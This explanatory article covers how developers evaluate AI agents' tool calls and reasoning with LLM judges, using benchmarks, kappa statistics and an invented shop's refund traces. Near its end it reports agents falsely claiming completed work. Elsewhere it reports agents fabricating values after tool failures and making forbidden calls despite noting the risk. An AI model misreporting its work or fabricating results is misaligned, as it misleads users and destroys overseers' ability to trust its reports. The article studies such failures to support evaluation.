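# Evaluating tool use and reasoning in multi-agent systems with LLM judges

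## Agents, tool calls, traces and LLM judges

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps and can use tools, such as a function that looks up an order or pays out a refund. Checking whether an agent did its task properly is harder than marking a written answer, because the agent may also have changed a database or sent an email while working. When several agents work on one task, one agent's mistake can also carry over unnoticed into the next agent's work. Many developers use another language model, called an LLM judge, to read the output or the record of the run and return a verdict or a score. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often LLM judges are right about agents.

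### Tools and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. The code that turns it into an agent, called a scaffold, supplies the instructions, keeps the history of the task, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results to the model. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and either may cause a bad score.

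A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The model knows which functions exist because the scaffold gives it a tool schema for each one, a formal description of the tool's name, its arguments, their types and which of them the call must contain. In an invented web shop, the schema of a refund tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pay money back to the customer for one order.",
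  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

And a call that fits it:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 40.00}}
```

The application, not the model, runs the function. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a five-step loop. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools, and the model responds with a tool call. The application runs the matching code and sends the output back to the model, which either writes its reply or makes another call. Until the application runs the code, a tool call is a proposal that the application can refuse.

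OpenAI also offers a strict mode that makes calls follow their schema. In this mode, the amount will be a number, but no schema can guarantee that 40.00 is the right number or that this customer should get a refund.

### Several agents on one task

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a collection of agents that interact through orchestration. In practice, each agent has a role, with its own instructions and often its own tools. In one common arrangement, a lead agent called the orchestrator plans the work, assigns parts of it to other agents and combines the results. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the company's programming agent, Claude Code, works this way. The main agent edits files and runs commands itself, and uses subagents when it needs to search a large codebase. Each subagent has access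 only to its own context and returns a summary of what it found.

A handoff is any point at which one agent passes a task, message or result to another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word only when control of the conversation moves to a specialist, as opposed to when a manager calls specialists as tools and writes the reply itself. The wider sense is more useful to an evaluator because information can be lost in both cases. Anthropic warns that critical details in orchestrated systems often get lost or summarised away after several handoffs.

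A task may not need more than one agent. Cemri and colleagues note that multi-agent systems often perform only minimally better than single agents, and OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent because each added agent brings more prompts, traces and points that need approval.

A trace, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the full record of a run. It contains the messages, the agents' stated reasoning, the tool calls and the tool results, in order. The run, from request to end, is called an episode. Here are the first six entries of a trace from the invented shop, where a triage agent sorts requests and a refund agent pays refunds.

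| Step | Who or what | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer, request | The kettle in order A-1042 arrived broken and I would like my money back. |
| 2 | Triage agent, reasoning | The refund agent will need the price, so the order record comes first. |
| 3 | Triage agent, tool call | `get_order(order_id="A-1042")` |
| 4 | Order system, tool result | Kettle, 40.00, delivered 1 December |
| 5 | Triage agent, handoff to refund agent | Kettle in A-1042 broken on arrival. Refund 40.00. |
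| 6 | Refund agent, tool call | `issue_refund(order_id="A-1042", amount=40.00)` |

Every call here fits its schema, and the reasoning in step 2 is sensible. But suppose the shop requires a photo before refunding a damaged item. Neither agent asked for one. The triage agent passed on the customer's claim as though someone had checked it, and nothing in the refund agent's input gave it reason to doubt the claim.

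### The answer, the state and the path

Whether an evaluator detects the missing photo depends on what it examines. It can examine the final answer, which is what the agents told the customer; the final state of the environment, which here is the shop's database after the episode; or the path, which is the sequence of reasoning, calls and handoffs that led to both.

If the refund call in step 6 fails because the customer's card has expired, the refund agent may still write to the customer that the money is on its way. The final answer then reads well, but the database contains no refund. Anthropic also distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome, using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

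If the call succeeds instead, the message is true and the database contains one refund of 40.00, which is what the shop would want for a kettle that really was broken. The answer and the state are both fine. Only the path shows that nobody asked for the photo, so the next customer could get 40.00 for a kettle that works.

Checking the path is also hard, because a task can usually be done well in more than one way. An agent might find the order through the customer's email address, ask for the photo, and then pay. If the evaluator requires the calls to match an expected list exactly, that agent fails for taking a harmless extra step.

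All of these comparisons need a reference, meaning the known correct answer, tool-call sequence or final state that an evaluator compares a run against. The person who writes the reference may not anticipate every acceptable solution. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the evaluation as written, although Anthropic says the result was better for the customer.

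### Where the LLM judge came from

Where a reference exists, ordinary code can often compare an output with it quickly, cheaply and consistently. LLM judges came into use for tests without a reference. By 2023, developers wanted to know which of two chatbots gave better replies to open-ended requests such as "write a travel blog post". Human raters could judge this, but they were slow and expensive. Automatic measures at the time mostly counted the words a reply shared with a sample answer, which helps little when many different replies would be acceptable.

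In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested strong language models as substitutes for human raters and named the practice. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and collected public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where two anonymous models answered the same question. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

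The same study had already found that GPT-4 judged maths answers less reliably without a reference solution. On ten questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked, but that the wrong answers it was judging misled it.

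Developers then applied the method to agents, for two practical reasons. The first is that a deployed system usually has no reference. A benchmark's designers can work out in advance what the database should contain at the end of a run, but nobody has done this for a live customer request. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) calls this the common deployment scenario; the judge then has to infer what a correct run would have been from the request and the tool schemas alone.

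The other reason is the amount of reading. The traces that Cemri and colleagues studied averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Six experts closely examined 150 of the 1,642 traces, which took each of them over 20 hours. The researchers used an LLM judge to label the rest according to MAST, their taxonomy of multi-agent failures.

Judging an agent's tool calls is different from judging chat replies, where the judge has to predict which reply people would prefer. According to Verma and colleagues, a judge of tool calls has to check that the agent picked the right tools, gave them well-formed arguments, called them in an order that respects their dependencies and covered everything the user asked for. A judge can be good at one of these checks and fail at another. They also observe that the field started using LLM judges to evaluate agents without first testing how reliable the judges are at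 this task.

An ordinary LLM judge also sees only what the evaluator gives it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents such a judge as a function, ŷ = J(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the thing under evaluation, *C* is the context the evaluator supplies, such as a list of criteria or a reference, and ŷ is the verdict. If *x* is a trace that does not record what ended up in a file or a database, the judge has to guess. In the case of the expired card, a judge would catch the false message only if the trace included the error from the payment system. One response is the agentic judge, which opens the files or queries the database before it decides.

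### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually test a judge by having people label some runs as pass or fail, then measuring how often the judge gives the same label. This agreement rate is easy to understand, but it can be very misleading when nearly all the runs belong to one class.

An LLM judge can agree with human labels on 92 of 100 runs and still miss four of the five runs that the humans failed. This happens when the judge also fails five runs, but only one of them is a run the humans failed. The four failures it misses and the four good runs it wrongly fails make up the eight disagreements.

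Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.92 in the example. The chance agreement pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall shares of passes and fails but assigned them independently. They would both pass a run with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and both fail it with probability 0.05 × 0.05, so pₑ is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common but rather arbitrary convention, values above 0.6 count as good.

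| 100 runs | Both pass | Judge passes, humans fail | Judge fails, humans pass | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from the example | 91 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 92% | 0.16 |
| Judge that passes everything | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Same number of errors, half the runs bad | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 |

The middle row is the worrying one because a judge that approves every run without reading it gets a higher agreement rate than one that catches some failures. The second column counts false passes, which are runs that the judge passed but a human labeled as failures. These are usually the errors that matter most.

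Published results also show this effect. When Cemri and colleagues first compared their judge with human experts, before adding worked examples to its prompt, its accuracy was 0.89 and its kappa 0.58. The effect was more extreme in *AdversaBench* (2026), in which three judge models voted on whether a model had failed on difficult inputs. Nearly all the verdicts were "fail". Llama 3.3 70B passed 3% of the cases and another judge passed 10%. The two agreed on 86.7% of cases, below the 87.3% expected by chance, so their kappa was −0.05.

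Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judge models on MT-Bench and found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the human raters 85% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. Part of this gap is probably an artefact, because the raw figure excludes comparisons that the human raters called a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

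Some statisticians think kappa, not percent agreement, is the misleading number. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 medical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Almost all the trials randomised individuals. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, yet kappa was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1. Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and gave 0.88 on the same ratings.

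AC1 may well be the better choice for classifying trials. It looks worse for checking a judge, because in the table above it would give the judge that passes everything a higher score (0.95) than the judge from the example (0.91). The complaint about kappa's confidence interval is fair, however, because with so few failures in the sample, a couple of verdicts can more than double kappa. If the judge from the example had caught two of the five bad runs instead of one, and wrongly failed three good ones instead of four, its kappa would have risen from 0.16 to 0.37. Labelling another hundred runs would help only to the extent that some of them were bad.

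## Checking a proposed tool call

Anyone who labels a run as a pass or a fail must first decide what makes a tool call wrong. A call can go wrong in at least eight ways, and code catches some of them much more easily than others. The table lists them roughly in the order an evaluator can check them, with examples from the invented shop.

| Question | Example of the error | Can code decide? |
|---|---|---|
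| Did the task need a tool at all? | The customer says thank you and the agent looks up the order again | Only if someone has labelled the request beforehand |
| Is it the right tool? | The agent issues store credit to a customer who wanted money back | With a reference, mostly |
| Do the arguments fit the schema? | The refund call has no amount | Yes |
| Are the values right? | The agent refunds 400.00 for a 40.00 kettle | For IDs, dates and amounts, given a source for the right value |
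| Does the order respect dependencies? | The agent pays before it looks up the price | Yes, once someone has listed the dependencies |
| Do the calls cover the whole request? | The customer asked about two orders and the agent dealt with one | With a reference; otherwise it takes judgement |
| Did the rules allow the call at that moment? | The agent pays before the customer has sent a photo | If the rule is precise enough to program |
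| Did the agent use the result correctly? | The order record says 40.00 and the agent tells the customer 45.00 | For copied values; interpretation takes judgement |

### The need for a tool and the choice of tool

Code cannot tell from a message whether it needs a tool. But benchmark designers can write requests that should produce no calls, and code then only has to check that the list of calls is empty. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which has become the standard benchmark for tool calling, tests whether models can abstain on such requests.

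Models often fail such tests because a tool looks relevant. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compared three models, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, on 240 BFCL requests that needed no call. The models made 17, 11 and 6 needless calls. The available tool always overlapped with the request in its name or parameters. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when given a request about traffic laws in Texas.

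*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) points out that a model that fails to respond at all can do well on the empty-list check. The check also treats all the alternatives to a call as equal, so an agent can pass by making up an answer when it should have asked for a missing order number. When2Call, a benchmark that Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) use in *From Text to Voice*, therefore tests whether a model knows when to call a tool, when to answer directly and when to ask for clarification.

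Code can check the choice of tool by comparing its name with the one in the reference, but this goes wrong when two tools do the same job. Verma and colleagues had a person review their rule-based scorer's scores for 120 difficult cases, and the reviewer disagreed with nine of the tool selection scores. Some disagreements involved tools with different names but the same purpose, such as `validate_jurisdictional_limits` and `assess_jurisdictional_limits`. In others, the agent had made an extra call that the reviewer found reasonable.

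### The arguments

Code can fully determine whether the arguments fit the schema. BFCL also compares the whole call with a reference. It parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, which records the function name and the value of each argument. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this method allows differences in formatting and argument order but enforces types strictly.

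*Live API-Bench* (2025) lists the errors that BFCL's analysis script checks for. The script first checks that it can parse the output, then that the number of calls and their format are right. Next it checks for function names that do not exist, wrong functions, missing arguments and unexpected arguments, and then for wrong values or types. It classifies each failed case by the first error it finds, so a low count of wrong values may only mean that many calls failed an earlier check.

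Values are harder to check because they depend on what the user meant. An order number has one right value, and code can compare it with the reference. The scorer in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) normalises both values before comparing them. But a search phrase or the body of an email can have many acceptable forms. *PluginEval* (2026) uses an LLM judge for such values and sorts the errors by the judge's explanation into wrong times, missing arguments and other wrong values.

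An evaluator who checks only whether a call fits the schema can miss many errors. Laskar and colleagues gave a model spoken versions of requests it had handled correctly as text. When the model failed, its call often had the right general structure but a wrong argument value.

### Order, coverage, permission and results

Order matters only where one call depends on another, and code can check it if someone has listed the dependencies. Checking whether the calls cover the whole request also needs a reference. Without one, somebody has to split the request into parts and decide which calls deal with each, and people may disagree about what a request like "please sort out my kettle" includes.

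Whether the rules allow a call depends on what happened before it. The shop could program its application to refuse `issue_refund` until `check_refund_policy` has returned a yes. The application is the best place for this check, because an evaluator can only report a forbidden write (a change to stored data that the rules do not allow) after it has happened. But many company policies, such as "be generous with loyal customers", are too vague to program easily.

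*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that checking tool calls with simple rules leaves out a great deal. Code checked whether the agent had called every required tool, whether it had called an unavailable tool without recovering, and whether the conversation had ended. Five LLM judges also assessed whether the agent had followed the procedure and whether it had claimed actions that it never took. Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, passed 86.8% of the 500 scenarios according to the code and 10.8% according to the judges on average. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 90.6% and 45.0%. The gap is not a count of real failures, since the pass rate for GPT-5.4 ranged from 33.8% to 58.6% depending on the judge.

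Code can also check whether the agent copied a result correctly. If `get_order` returned a price of 40.00 and the refund is 400.00, comparing the two numbers reveals the error. It takes judgement to tell whether the agent understood a courier's note or gave enough weight to a warning. T-Eval, a benchmark that *TinyLLM* (2025) describes, scores the understanding and review of results separately from planning and from finding the right tool.

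### Four rule-based scores

AgentJudgeBench quantifies several of these checks. Verma and colleagues took its data format from BFCL, where a test case consists of a request, typed tool schemas and the expected calls. They extended the format from single-turn calls to workflows of two to five calls that depend on one another. Each case offers 8 to 19 tools, and the expected plan uses about a quarter of them. The agent must write its whole plan before any tool runs, so the scores don't measure how it would use the results.

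Let E be the list of expected calls and G the list of proposed calls. The tool selection and coverage scores depend only on which tools appear in each list, not how often. Let *n* be the number of different tools in E, *found* the number of those that also appear in G, *missing* the number that do not, and *extra* the number of different tools that appear only in G.

Tool selection = max(0, 1 − (*extra* + *missing*) / *n*)

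Parameter structure = the average of *s*(*g*) over all proposed calls *g*

Sequence = (number of positions at which G and E name the same tool) / (number of calls in E)

Coverage = *found* / *n*

In the parameter score, *s*(*g*) is 1 if the call has exactly the expected argument names, and 0.5 if it has all of them plus extra ones. It is 0 if an expected name is missing or if the tool does not appear in E. Special cases deal with empty lists.

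Suppose the shop expects four calls and the agent proposes these:

| Position | Expected call | Proposed call | Same tool? | *s*(*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_customer` | `get_customer` | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | `get_order` | `get_order`, with one extra argument | Yes | 0.5 |
| 3 | `check_refund_policy` | `issue_refund` | No | 1 |
| 4 | `issue_refund` | `send_email` | No | 0 |

One tool, `send_email`, is extra and another, `check_refund_policy`, is missing, so the tool selection score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The parameter structure score is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. Two of the four positions match, so the sequence score is 0.5. Coverage is 3/4 = 0.75, and the mean of the four scores is 0.59.

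None of these numbers shows that the agent's most serious error was issuing a refund without checking the policy, because the formulas treat the policy check like any other missing tool. Another agent might check the policy but skip `get_customer`, with the same extra argument and the same email at the end. It would get the same scores for tools, parameters and coverage, but every call would come one place early, so its sequence score would be 0 and its mean 0.47. If the order record already identifies the customer, this plan is much safer than the first, but it scores lower.

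An agent that makes all four expected calls correctly and then issues the refund a second time gets 1.0 on every score. The second refund doesn't lower any score because it adds no new tool, its arguments have the right names, and the sequence score ignores calls after the end of the expected list. BFCL's rule for parallel calls, at least as *UniACE* (2026) restates it in a judge prompt, would catch the repeat because it compares the calls as a set and requires their number to match.

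The parameter score compares names and ignores values, so a refund of 4,000.00 scores as well as one of 40.00. It ignores values because an agent that plans everything in advance cannot know what the earlier tools will return, and has to write placeholders for some of the later arguments. Ignoring values makes sense for a benchmark of plans, but it makes the score a poor test of a call that an application is about to run.

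The half mark for extra arguments is harder to defend. The human reviewer agreed with 92.7% of the scores overall but with only 82.5% of those for parameters. In about 16 of the 21 disagreements over parameters, the agent had added an argument that the tool's schema allowed but the reference did not use. The only reviewer saw the scorer's marks before judging them, so the true error rate may be higher.

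Two of the four metrics overlap by definition, although Verma and colleagues describe all four as orthogonal. The tool selection score is the coverage score minus *extra* / *n*, unless it reaches zero. A missing tool therefore lowers both scores, and often the sequence score too, so the mean counts the omission more than once. Developers should look at the four scores separately to find out what went wrong, and should check dangerous calls with specific rules.

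### Dependency graphs

Matching calls by position also gives low scores to plans that are as good as the reference. In one of Verma and colleagues' examples, a customer wants to know whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual for them. The expected plan measures how unusual the purchase's time is, then how unusual its amount is, then combines the two. Llama 3.3 70B made the first two calls in the opposite order. Neither call depends on the other, but the sequence score was 0.33 because only the last call was in its expected place.

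A dependency graph handles this better. Each call is a node, and an arrow from one call to another means the first must finish before the second can start. The arrows must not form a cycle, because no call in the cycle could ever start. Code can then check that a plan puts each pair of calls joined by an arrow in the right order, and accept any plan that passes.

AgentJudgeBench labels every case with one of six shapes. The examples and counts of valid orders below are illustrative, and the last column gives the number of cases in the benchmark.

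| Shape | Example from the shop | Valid orders | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Find the order, check the policy, pay the refund | 1 | 812 |
| Fan-out | Find the order, then look up its delivery, payment and warranty | 6 | 399 |
| Fan-in | Get quotes from three couriers, then compare them | 6 | 1,049 |
| Diamond | Find the order, check the stock and the address, then send a replacement | 2 | 501 |
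| Optional enrichment | Find the order and pay the refund, perhaps looking up past complaints first | Depends on whether the agent makes the optional call | 823 |
| Loop-like | Ask the courier for the parcel's status until it arrives | Depends on how often the agent has to ask | 224 |

Position matching works for the linear shape. In the fan-in example, it gives full marks to only one of six valid orders, and with five couriers it would be one of 120. For a loop, no fixed list can specify how many times the agent should ask, so the evaluator needs the tool results to check whether the agent stopped at the right time. LLM judges also seem to find some shapes harder. They matched the rule-based scores best on fan-out cases, where they can check each branch separately, and worst on fan-in and loop-like ones.

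Someone still has to draw the graph correctly, because adding an arrow only where one call needs another's output would miss some dependencies. For example, `issue_refund` needs only an order number and an amount, so it would run without the policy check. The arrow between them comes from a shop rule that no tool schema contains.

### TRAJECT-Bench

AgentJudgeBench's tools are hypothetical. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, uses 1,228 working tools from RapidAPI, an online collection of programming interfaces. The tools cover ten areas, including travel, finance and music. The researchers ran each tool with various arguments and discarded the tools that failed. They also removed duplicate tools so that each step would have only one right tool.

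The benchmark has two of the simpler structures. In its parallel tasks, no call depends on another. In its chained tasks, each call after the first needs something from an earlier one. For example, an agent might look up a city, use the result to find hotels there, and request the details of one hotel. Most tasks need between three and ten tools. There are 1,870 chained tasks and 2,000 parallel ones, and each parallel task comes in two wordings. The simple wording states what the user wants, such as hotels sorted by review score, while the hard wording only implies it by asking for hotels with a good record.

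He and colleagues score the path in several ways. Exact match requires the right set of tools and, for chains, the right order. Inclusion is the share of the expected tools that the model chose, and a third metric compares the arguments, including their values, with the reference. Order has no separate score, so readers can't tell from a failed exact match on a chain whether the model chose the wrong tools or put the right ones in the wrong order.

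| Model | Exact match, simple wording | Exact match, hard wording | Inclusion, hard wording | Exact match, chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.851 | 0.442 | 0.652 | 0.807 |
| Claude 4 | 0.846 | 0.445 | 0.668 | 0.819 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.833 | 0.439 | 0.669 | 0.825 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.815 | 0.321 | 0.666 | 0.821 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.676 | 0.135 | 0.554 | 0.583 |

These models are more than a year old, so the kinds of errors they made are more interesting now than how many they made. Hard wording lowered every model's performance much more than chaining did. Claude 3.7 found over half of the right tools on the hard requests, but it rarely chose exactly the right set.

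Exact match also fell as tasks needed more tools, most steeply between three and five. He et al. call this step the main bottleneck. However, some of the fall would occur even if each tool were no harder to get right. A model that independently gets each tool right 90% of the time would get all three tools right 73% of the time and all five right 59% of the time.

The failed cases show four patterns:

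- **Confusing similar tools.** For a list of hotel amenity codes, a model chose Airbnb's amenities tool over the hotel one from Priceline.
- **Ignoring the parameters.** A request for airports in France led a model to a tool that lists airports but has no way to specify a country.
- **Making redundant calls.** For a trip to Zurich and Geneva, a model downloaded every airport code in the world. It also called a railway tool, although the user had asked about hotels and airports.
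- **Missing the intent.** A user wanted somewhere that "past guests have loved", and the model searched for locations without sorting hotels by their reviews.

The scaffold sometimes causes a wrong choice of tool. When a search function picked 20 tools for the model based on the request, it found fewer than 60% of the tools that the hard requests needed. Claude 4's exact match on these requests was 0.03 with one search at the start and 0.47 when the scaffold searched again before each step. An evaluator who sees only the calls would blame the model for not choosing a tool it was never offered.

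Most of the main results come from plans that the models wrote in one go. The agent couldn't notice a mistake from a tool's result and correct it, so the scores may understate what it could do in practice. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reuses the benchmark but lets the agent search for tools and try again after a wrong call.

He and colleagues also had Claude 4 rate each plan without access to the reference. Its average ratings rose and fell with exact-match scores, and they conclude that the judge is a good substitute. Averages can agree even when many individual verdicts do not, so this is weak evidence that the judge rates any single plan correctly.

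Some of the reference answers are also debatable. One request is for "a quick read on recent air pollution", and the benchmark marks the tool for historical data as right and the one for current data as wrong. Another is for hotel reviews from Priceline. The reference call looks up hotel number 700022612, which appears in neither wording of the request, and the tool returned an error message that no reviews were found. A model could match that call only by taking the number from somewhere else, such as a default value in the tool's schema. The hard wording is a request for the pros and cons of "central options", which a lookup of one hotel could not provide. At least part of the drop from simple to hard wording may therefore come from references that no longer fit the request.

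## Checking the reasoning behind a tool call

An agent can make the right tool call for a bad reason. It might refund 40.00 because another customer's kettle cost 40.00, and this one happens to cost the same. A rule that compares the call with a reference will pass it, but the same reasoning would produce the wrong refund if the next kettle had a different price.

Reasoning here means the text an agent writes to explain a call. It is sound if it uses only facts that the agent got from the user or the tools, and if the call follows from them. A call is right if the true facts and the shop's rules allow it. All four combinations can occur:

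| | Right call | Wrong call |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | The order record gives the price as 40.00, a photo shows the broken kettle, and the agent refunds 40.00 | The agent does the same, but the record is out of date and the customer paid only 30.00 |
| **Bad reasoning** | The agent takes the price from someone else's order, which happens to match | The agent assumes that kettles cost about 50.00 and refunds 50.00 |

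Some reasoning sounds plausible but relies on facts nobody has checked. For example, the refund agent in the earlier trace could write that a kettle broken on arrival qualifies for a refund, even though nobody had confirmed that the kettle was broken.

Correct tool calls made for bad reasons may be fairly common. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues of airline tasks in τ²-bench, where 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data involved a hidden policy violation even when the final state was correct.

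### Evidence before the action

Code can check whether an agent had enough evidence without reading its reasoning. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 656 cases that list the facts an agent must establish before it acts. To refund a duplicate charge, for example, the agent has to establish that the charge is a duplicate, that the rules allow a refund, and how much the charge was. The evaluator records which tool result established each fact, and for which charge. An amount of $49.99 read from one charge does not count as evidence about another, even if the amounts are the same.

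Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two scaffolds. On tasks that needed a single action, the agents that acted did so before they had all the evidence in 37 to 67% of runs, depending on the model and scaffold. When they acted after collecting all of it, they nearly always succeeded. Three of the model and scaffold pairs were also given the same cases as fixed proposals to allow, block or defer. They judged at least 95% of these proposals correctly but completed at most 52% of the cases when they had to investigate themselves, so the main weakness was in gathering evidence. When the researchers made one decisive record unavailable in a further test, three agents still acted in about half of the runs.

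The ledger shows what an agent could have known when it acted, but not whether it used that knowledge. Someone also has to list the necessary facts for every case, which is realistic for refunds but much harder for open-ended work.

Evidence can also be missing because a tool failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10 to 25% of such cases, agents asserted a value they did not have or invented a reason for withholding one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure, and adding one sentence about failed tools to the prompt cut the rate roughly tenfold.

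Faulty data that looks normal is harder to handle. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents go wrong when they accept such data when they first receive it. Their reasoning may then match the tool result, so an evaluator needs another source to find the error. The paper suggests comparing answers with known facts where possible. Two LLM judges agreed with a kappa of 0.91 when they did this, but only 0.58 when they labelled the agents' behaviour.

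### From the reasoning to the call

Suppose an agent writes that it will check the refund policy for order A-1042. It might then call a different tool, check the policy for another order, or make no call. It might also issue a refund it never mentioned. A judge prompt in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) has a separate label for each of these mismatches. The prompt also tells the judge not to penalise an agent for thinking further before making the announced call, or for making a call that an earlier turn explains.

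A mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its tool call can be serious. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for cases in which an agent identifies a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden call anyway. Reasoning-action mismatch is also common enough to have its own entry in MAST.

An agent's action can match its stated decision even when the decision does not follow from its reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used simulated poker to separate the step from reasoning to decision from the step from decision to action. The agent had to write down its equity (the share of the pot its hand should win on average), the pot odds (the share it needed to break even), a betting rule and its decision. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. Under its own rule, it should have raised because its equity exceeded the pot odds by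 more than 0.05. It matched the bet instead, saying that its hand was only marginally strong.

Haiku's actions contradicted its stated decisions only 0.7% of the time, but the decisions themselves were less reliable. About a third of the 653 wrong decisions that Wang could analyse broke the rule the agent had just written, and nearly all of these were too cautious. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut these rule-breaking errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Such errors made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's analysable errors, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

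If a decision breaks Wang's rule, the written reasoning does not support it. The decision may still be good, because the rule is a simple threshold and playing cautiously against several opponents may sometimes be good poker.

The apparent mismatch between decision and action also depends on how an evaluator extracts the decision. When a program searched Haiku's free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent mismatch rose from 0.7% to 26%, because the text mentioned several options before the final decision. Asking agents to put their decision on a separate line is an easy way to avoid this.

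### Keeping to the plan

On longer tasks, an agent often writes a plan first. It should sometimes abandon the plan, for example if the order record shows that the customer has already received a refund. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the agent followed its plan and, if not, whether it gave a good reason for the change.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, include this check in their Goal-Plan-Action framework. It has five metrics, each with its own LLM judge:

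- **Goal fulfilment:** whether the outcome meets the user's goals.
- **Plan quality:** whether the plan suits the goal, and whether any new plan deals with the problem that prompted it.
- **Plan adherence:** whether the actions follow the current plan.
- **Logical consistency:** whether each step rests on earlier context, and whether the agent follows its instructions and acknowledges errors.
- **Execution efficiency:** whether the agent avoids unnecessary steps.

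One judge scores tool selection and another scores tool calling. They complement the two plan metrics, quality and adherence, which need separate scores because an agent can follow a bad plan perfectly.

Jia and colleagues evaluated the judges, which used Claude Sonnet 4, using 117 traces from TRAIL, a dataset in which experts have marked the errors. They developed the prompts on half of the traces and tested the judges on the other half, which contained 281 errors. Together, the judges caught 267 of these errors (95%) and correctly located 241 in the trace (86%). TRAIL's own single judge caught 154 and located 138. The new judges caught all 129 high-impact errors but only 46 of the 57 low-impact ones.

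| Judge | Test errors of its kind | Caught | Located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 140 | 83% | 72% |
| Execution efficiency | 119 | 93% | 83% |
| Plan adherence | 64 | 89% | 86% |
| Plan quality | 15 | 67% | 53% |
| Tool selection | 104 | 97% | 64% |
| Tool calling | 128 | 97% | 41% |

Some of the advantage over the single judge probably comes from having several judges read each trace, because each additional judge may catch an error the others missed. The framework's judges also saw worked examples from the development half.

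The results do not show how often the judges object to a correct step. Jia and colleagues report a precision of 0.51 for plan adherence and 0.37 for plan quality, and attribute the low figures to false positives. But their accuracy figures add up only if every case counted is one of the 281 marked errors, so the false positives seem to be real errors that the annotators had assigned to other metrics. Catching 95% of the errors therefore does not show that a judge can tell errors from correct steps, since a judge that objected to every step could do the same.

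The second dataset consisted of 17 traces from Snowflake's data-analysis agent. On a three-point scale, the logical consistency judge agreed with human scores on 76% of traces and the efficiency judge on 88%. With so few traces, one changed verdict moves either figure by about six percentage points.

### Claims of work never done

An agent may also report something it never did. In one example from *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of queries while cleaning up a Gmail account. It deleted nothing but reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the requested songs on Spotify but abandoned the requested removals. It reported the additions and marked the task complete without mentioning the removals. An evaluator can notice that kind of omission only by comparing the report with the original request.

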